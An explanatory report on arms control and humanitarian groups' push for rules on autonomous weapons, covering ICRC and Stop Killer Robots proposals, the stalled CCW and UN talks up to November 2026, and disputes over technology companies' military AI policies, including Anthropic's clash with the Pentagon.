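# Arms control and humanitarian groups on technology firms and autonomous weapons

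## The groups, the weapons and the rules they want

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use some, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, and by the end of November 2026 they had not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. Arms control and humanitarian groups want binding law. Many of them also argue that technology companies have gained too much say over the limits on military AI through their contracts, usage policies and sales arguments.

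### The organisations

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. By June 2026 it had more than 300 members in over 75 countries, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch, a founding member, coordinated the coalition until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee, alongside Amnesty International, the British weapons-law group Article 36 and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Several of those involved had done similar work before. Human Rights Watch, for example, chairs the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines.

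The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, has a different role from the other groups. It helped originate the Geneva Conventions, which give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. It can do that work only while every side in a war accepts it as neutral, so it mostly makes legal arguments to governments through position papers, draft treaty wording and private talks. It treats preparing new rules of war as part of its job. It also makes public appeals. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but left open whether those limits should be law, policy or shared practice. It did not call for new binding rules until May 2021 (ICRC, 2021).

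### How an autonomous weapon works

After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. Software or a simple mechanism compares those readings with a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. When something matches, the weapon attacks. The person chose the pattern and the area but does not know which object will match, or exactly when and where.

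The definition does not mention AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal position paper of late 2025, treats landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they explode when they sense a footstep or a vehicle. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, also qualify. A drone does not qualify if it only steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked.

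An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person. Because that person formally decides, the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. After reports appeared about the software Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) classed it as decision support but argued that the same pursuit of speed had eroded human control there too. The ICRC, in a set of questions and answers, warns that automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, can lead an officer to approve a list of targets without properly checking it. It also sees possible benefits, such as gathering information about where civilians are before an attack.

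### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may strike only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting and only while they do so. They may not attack anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through wounds, sickness or surrender.
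- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three duties fall on people and depend on the facts at the time. A gunner who fires at one truck can look at it, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, including any foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC argues that this is manageable only if somebody keeps the number of possible outcomes small. Its argument assumes that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and it acknowledges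 that lawyers disagree about that.

### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants two bans on autonomous weapons, and limits on those the bans don't cover. Its core position has not changed since 2021, though its later papers add legal argument and treaty wording.

The first ban covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC likens using an opaque system to "blind firing". The concern is greatest for machine learning systems, particularly those that keep changing after launch, and for swarms, whose joint behaviour a commander may be able to predict only as a range of probabilities. Lawyers who review new weapons cannot assess an unpredictable one, and after a bad strike nobody could explain why it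 hit what it did. This also raises an ethical objection, since moral responsibility requires a person who actually deliberated about the attack.

The second ban covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly. The legal argument is that sensors can learn little about a person's legal status. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if the aim is to sell them, but is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder a rifle. Even humans disagree about some signals, as some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC adds that deploying such weapons in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no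 survivors.

The practical argument comes from landmines. States first tried to regulate them, in 1980 and again in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay live. Most then decided that these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those in 1997. The ICRC concludes from this that even if armies could in theory use such weapons lawfully, they overwhelmingly do not. It also expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and police forces. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the treaty outlaw systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly the language of the mine ban.

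The ethical argument does not depend on the points above. The ICRC calls the automated killing of people "death by algorithm" because it reduces a human life to sensor data and removes the chance that a soldier who could lawfully shoot will decide not to.

For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC would combine these limits:

- on targets, allowing only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships
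- on how long the weapon operates and over what area
- on scale, including the number of engagements
- on situations, allowing use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on supervision, so that a person can as far as feasible watch, intervene and switch the weapon off, with a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where that is not feasible

The limit on targets matters because some objects are military objectives only temporarily. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus is one only while it carries troops. If it is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon finds it, the strike hits a civilian object. Likewise, a weapon set to find the model of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over may instead find one full of fleeing families. The limits on time, area and scale address the same problem, because the commander's assumptions are more likely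 to go out of date the longer the weapon operates and the more ground it covers. Keeping civilians out of the area makes proportionality far easier to judge, and supervision makes it possible to call off an attack. The limits also have an ethical basis, since a machine process can kill people even when the machine is looking for a vehicle. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use such weapons in these ways already.

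### Three weapons under the proposal

The ICRC's proposal would not ban a warship's automatic missile defence on the open sea. The gun fires when radar detects a fast object closing on the ship and its track fits the profile of an incoming missile. The target is a military objective by nature, the software is generally simple and rule-based, the gun covers a small area, and an operator can stop it. In a crowded harbour, the proposal's limit on civilian presence would require the crew to keep traffic away or leave the automatic mode off.

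The second ban covers a small drone that searches its camera images for human shapes and attacks when it finds one, however carefully it is used. Even if the operators send it only over a trench line with no civilian for miles, some of the soldiers there will be wounded or trying to surrender, and a profile that matches human shapes will match them too. If the drone sends its picture to an operator who decides whether to strike that particular person, it is no longer an autonomous weapon and the proposal doesn't cover it. The difference between the two is small. In 2021 the ICRC described sentry guns at certain borders and bases that select human targets by themselves and then wait for a person to authorise fire; a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would remove the wait.

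The ban also depends on what the weapon is designed to target, not on who dies. The ICRC would restrict but not ban a drone designed to attack tanks, even though it kills the crew inside.

The third weapon uses an opaque learned model to attack military vehicles in a town. The first ban applies if its users cannot say what will trigger a strike. Even if the developers made the model thoroughly predictable, the weapon would still break the limit on situations because civilians live in the town, and it would break the limit on targets if its target profile included ordinary trucks. Existing law already treats some uses as indiscriminate attacks, such as activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The new rules would settle the matter before launch, without an argument about what the commander could reasonably have expected.

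### Where Stop Killer Robots differs

The campaign's proposal also has two tiers, but its wording focuses on the human rather than the weapon's effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that do not allow for "meaningful human control", and for positive obligations on the rest. To have such control, the user must understand how the system works and the place where it will operate, and must be able to anticipate the effects of an attack, explain them afterwards, and limit the weapon in time and space. A system that could change its type of target or area of operation mid-mission without human approval would not meet this standard.

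Stop Killer Robots has broadened its definition of autonomous weapons. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) aimed at "fully autonomous weapons", those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The campaign now includes anything that, once activated, applies force based on sensor input, and then separates the weapons it would forbid from those it would permit. Its treaty would therefore cover ship defences, as the ICRC's would, without banning them.

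The ICRC and the campaign would both ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the campaign relies more on ethical arguments. It would ban them even where a person keeps meaningful control, because they turn people into objects for machines to process, which it calls digital dehumanisation. It also warns of bias, since algorithms trained on data from unequal societies already do disproportionate harm to marginalised groups. The campaign's concerns extend to policing and border control, while the ICRC mentions law enforcement mainly as a risk of anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC is stricter in one respect, because its fixed limits on targets and civilian presence leave less to the user's judgement than a duty to understand the weapon and its surroundings.

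The difference in wording matters when diplomats define human control. The draft text before the Geneva working group in August 2026 linked human control to oversight by a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, human approval for changes of target or mission, and a means of deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep all of these. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) backed the text as a basis for negotiation but warned that discussion of control had narrowed to legal compliance, leaving out other concerns that a lawful strike could raise. Both groups and the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC also wanted to restore the limit to military objectives by nature, which earlier versions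 had included.

### The case against new law

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough, Reuters (2026) reported. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that IHL "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". It was willing to spell out how those rules apply, and had proposed draft articles with other states to do so.

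The ICRC concedes in its legal paper that a rigorous weapons review under existing law should already produce many of the limits it wants, but replies that states read the existing rules differently. Turkey, for example, told the September 2026 session that the draft's references to human judgement and control created no standard beyond existing IHL and should not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A treaty would establish one common reading. The ICRC also points out that states have often banned weapons that general law did not absolutely forbid, after weighing military usefulness against harm to people; they banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had fielded them.

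The two sides are closer than they sound on unpredictable weapons, since the ICRC thinks most of these are already illegal. They are further apart on the anti-personnel ban. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. A government can accept that and still want to judge case by case, as existing law allows, so this ban, at least, would change what governments may do.

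A second argument is that the machines may spare civilians. The United States, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), argued that the technology can help armies comply with IHL, and Israel told the UN in 2024 that such weapons may serve humanitarian as well as military considerations. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Washington feared that a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses by the countries that obeyed it. The weapons also have military advantages, since an autonomous drone can finish its attack when the enemy has jammed its radio link, and one operator can field many more of them.

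The ICRC answers that people use the weapons in either case, so we should compare people attacking targets they have chosen with people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen, who know less about what they will hit. Armies can have better sensors and guidance without giving up the choice of target. This is a good argument about what attackers know, but it does not prove that the strikes turn out worse. Soldiers under fire also make mistakes, and a slow, well-tested system might make fewer of a certain kind. The ICRC's other reply is weaker. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, which it published in June 2026, observes that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically sophisticated of today's wars. That may be due more to how the armies chose to fight than to the accuracy of their equipment.

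There is almost no field evidence on the disputed class of weapons. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. If later evidence favoured the weapons, it would weaken the ICRC's legal case for the anti-personnel ban but not its ethical case, which is that a machine should never select a person to kill, whatever its error rate.

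Neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on all autonomous weapons, although the name Stop Killer Robots can suggest otherwise. The ICRC says explicitly that it does not want one, and it allows for systems that nobody can supervise in real time, which leaves some room for operating under jamming. Some critics object to the very idea of a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticizes a "ban or bust" mentality towards weapons with considerable military value, but that is not the ICRC's position.

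The last objection is that nobody can define an autonomous weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) called the exact definition "hotly contested". By August 2026 the ICRC considered the draft's definition "workable and principled". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks told the September session that this definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Attackers who have identified a particular enemy formation have determined the group of targets themselves, but if they give the weapon a category and it determines which objects belong, the weapon counts as autonomous. Stop Killer Robots would keep the definition broad and leave the final wording to treaty negotiators. In *Box I* (2025), it also asked them to drop the word "lethal", since lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a feature of one.

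The word "unpredictable" is harder to define. When the ICRC published its position, the defence analyst Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to move to such terms, and the word's meaning is still unsettled. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and says that weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to fail this test. A drone that recognises tanks in camera images will normally rely on machine learning, but the ICRC's proposal sets no limit on how often it may mistake a tractor for a tank. The first ban could cover a large share of the new weapons that armies want if it is read strictly, but would forbid little that is not already illegal if it is read loosely.

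## How the UN talks work and why there is no treaty

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in two UN forums. In the CCW, the convention behind the Geneva talks, they can write binding rules, but any party can block a decision. In the General Assembly, a majority of the 193 member states can pass a resolution, but resolutions there are not binding. Most governments favour a treaty, but Russia and the United States can each block one in the CCW.

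### The two forums

The CCW dates from 1980. Its parties add protocols, each on a type of weapon, that bind only the states that join them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on UN conference documents. Since revising the landmine rules in 1996, the parties have added only one protocol, a 2003 agreement on clearing unexploded munitions.

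Consensus in the CCW means that no party objects. The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can hold up the agenda or the list of speakers, and the others cannot outvote it. A government can also block a protocol that it never intends to join. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus was once a goal for CCW parties and has become a condition for doing anything at all.

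Consensus also has defenders. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules work only if the states with advanced technology take part, and that this requires all of them to agree, 日本時事新聞 reported. A text that Russia, China and the United States have all accepted would cover far more of the world's autonomous weapons than one they reject.

In the General Assembly, resolutions on weapons start in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The committee votes in October or November, and the Assembly usually votes in plenary session in December. The two counts differ, mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

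### From expert meetings to a draft text

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The GGE is made up of government delegations, is open to every party, and also works by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, but they set no new limits on any weapon. A review conference in 2021 extended the talks without starting negotiations.

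In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more specific mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the review conference in 2026. Governments that disagreed about the outcome could all accept this wording because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. From 2024 the Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments.

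Support for that text grew quickly. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states at the end of 2025 that wanted to move to negotiations based on the text. By 4 September 2026 it counted 76, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership. Much of the increase came in March, when the African Group of CCW parties backed the text.

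Those states had endorsed the versions under discussion up to 31 August, the first day of the GGE's final session. The version the group adopted on 4 September was weaker. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight.

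日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted text still includes responsible human command, a means of stopping the weapon where feasible, and "suitable" limits on scale, types of target, duration and area. Under the text, states should also guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias. The ICRC's fixed limits are much stricter, because the GGE text lets each army decide what is suitable.

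The text also omits both bans that the ICRC wants. In a working paper for the review conference, the ICRC wrote that the GGE had failed to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. It added that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text. The ICRC thinks existing law already forbids most of those weapons, but an explicit ban would also give other states a standard for judging an army's weapons. A government that wants to make that judgment itself has a reason to oppose the ban even if it accepts the underlying law.

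### The General Assembly votes

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026. Austria then led the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241. It asked Guterres to collect views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems these weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was to consult governments, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and report within a year. The United States, Israel and Stop Killer Robots made their 2024 submissions in response.

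The plenary passed the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and the eleven countries that abstained included China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The United States voted in favour. The resolution was easy to support because it committed governments to little more than a report.

The Assembly has returned to the subject every year since. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining.

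| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | draft | 163–5–9 | still to come at the end of November |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the United States switched from yes in 2023 and 2024 to no in 2025. It voted no again on 29 October 2026, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China abstained. The 2026 text goes further than the first one by calling on CCW parties to proceed to negotiations.

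Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* publicised the 2026 result. The resolution refers to negotiating an instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding, so a vote for the resolution was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. Automated Decision Research separately counts the states that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument, and had counted 130 by September.

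The Assembly also has a separate track on military AI in general. States held informal exchanges on it in June 2026 under resolution 80/58. These exchanges can cover AI decision-support systems, which the CCW talks leave out, but they have no mandate to draft a treaty.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, calling the GGE's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. By then it was too late to meet the original deadline, and supporters could hope at most for a decision in 2026 to start negotiations.

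### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) cites a Guardian report that 50 states, including France and Germany, had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Three proposals were circulating when the conference began. The table shows them alongside the result and is based on the documents that 日本時事新聞 compared.

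| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | a new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| 2028 proposal | a new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | an instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that delegates should settle the remaining disputes in negotiations, without another round of discussion first.

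The United States said it preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratifications. It also repeated its earlier arguments about sparing civilians and its view that no new law is needed. Flexibility is a real advantage, but the argument about speed is weaker given the American timetable. The blinding laser protocol entered into force in less than three years, so a protocol agreed at the end of 2027 might apply by about 2030, soon after the first version of the American document.

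The dispute over procedure had begun the week before. At two smaller CCW meetings, Løvold reported, Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any state complained of a breach. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without an approved agenda.

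Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. To get around this, delegates met informally, with the EU and other observers outside the room, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of states that are not CCW parties.

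In the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's tally in its title. A clear majority backed the 2028 proposal, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but gives the most detailed published account of how the wording changed. By Thursday evening the important parts of the proposal stood in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed words. From Friday afternoon the supporters of a treaty gave way in stages. The text called in turn for:

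- a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand
- a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without that presumption
- an instrument that states would "negotiate, by consensus", and that would include prohibitions and restrictions (about 2:00 on Saturday).

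Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

The decision asks the GGE to write an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027. The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, since the group must now write the instrument and not just its elements, and has two years instead of three. But the GGE must agree on both the instrument and the recommendation by consensus,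 so the states that refused to negotiate in 2026 can also refuse a protocol in 2028.

Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats in the talks told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. But the United States had asked for a non-binding document and five more years, so its cooperation would not have produced a treaty mandate.

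Other governments relied to some extent on the two powers' opposition. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", although both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. The Guardian reported that China, by contrast, expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one. As long as Russia was certain to object, none of these governments had to show what it would sign. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

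Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said the process should work out which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate. In a 2026 statement, the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it saw a strong signal in the number of states that had wanted one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

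### Negotiating outside the CCW

Campaigners have twice seen states agree on a weapons ban outside the CCW after it failed to produce one. When the CCW's 1996 landmine rules fell short of a ban, Canada invited willing states to write one themselves, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty within a year. In 2006 the CCW failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and states adopted a convention in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

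The General Assembly offers another route to a treaty. It can convene a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It can also vote to adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by vote five days later.

Before the review conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Afterwards, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. The main argument for leaving the talks is that, without a veto, supporters could write both of the ICRC's bans into the text and would not have to trade them away in late-night negotiations.

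The main objection is that the major military powers would stay out. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the cluster munitions convention, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan's neighbours and its American ally do not join, a treaty would limit Japan's weapons but not theirs. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

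Part of this objection applies to the CCW, because Russia could just as easily decline to join a CCW protocol. The CCW's advantage is that a power that helped write a text might later accept it. After ten years of formal talks, Russia looks unlikely to do so. The chances may be better for China, and for American allies that want rules but not a break with Washington.

Supporters of a separate treaty also hope it would stigmatise the weapons and so restrain states that never join. The record on landmines is mixed. The United States limited its own use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and supplied such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Stigma may also work less well for autonomous weapons, because a drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered, whereas the remains of a mine are recognisable.

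## How companies are said to shape the rules for military AI

With no treaty in place, some of the most specific limits on military AI are in company policies and sales contracts. Campaigners object that companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like, and that private contracts should not determine what an army may do. They also accuse suppliers of pressing armies to adopt AI quickly, and criticise voluntary declarations on "responsible" AI for blurring states' existing duties. Court records and official memos document much of what happened with policies and contracts, but the claims about supplier pressure and voluntary declarations rest mostly on inference.

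### Google's pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google quietly joined as a contractor. When employees found out in 2018, thousands protested. They did not want Google in the business of war and feared that its AI could help kill people, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

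Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Amnesty International called the decision shameful. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said it showed why voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

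The groups are right that a company can easily withdraw such a policy. It is less clear how much this one limited the Pentagon while it lasted. Bloomberg reports that the break with Google set back military AI development, but Project Maven continued without the company. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, argues that armed forces may replace companies that turn down military work. The software firm Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System. US forces reportedly used it to identify targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

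### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

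In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry. In his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

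Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not reject such weapons in principle. He said they might prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a contract that allows any lawful use would let it use AI to assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

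The argument about weapons concerned future uses. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, supported Anthropic's technical judgement, writing that nobody should consider using a large language model in its current form in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

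### The ban and the court cases

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later, pointing out that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential.

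On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Accounts of that deal differ. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the agreement also contained principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but human responsibility is indeed a weaker standard than human choice of targets, because a commander can be responsible for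 a weapon that selects its own targets.

The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after this. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording, saying the two sides were "very close". Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In the meantime, US forces reportedly used the model in Iran as part of the Maven system.

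Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

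On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law covers any manipulation that could stop a product from working, whatever the motive. Even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat.

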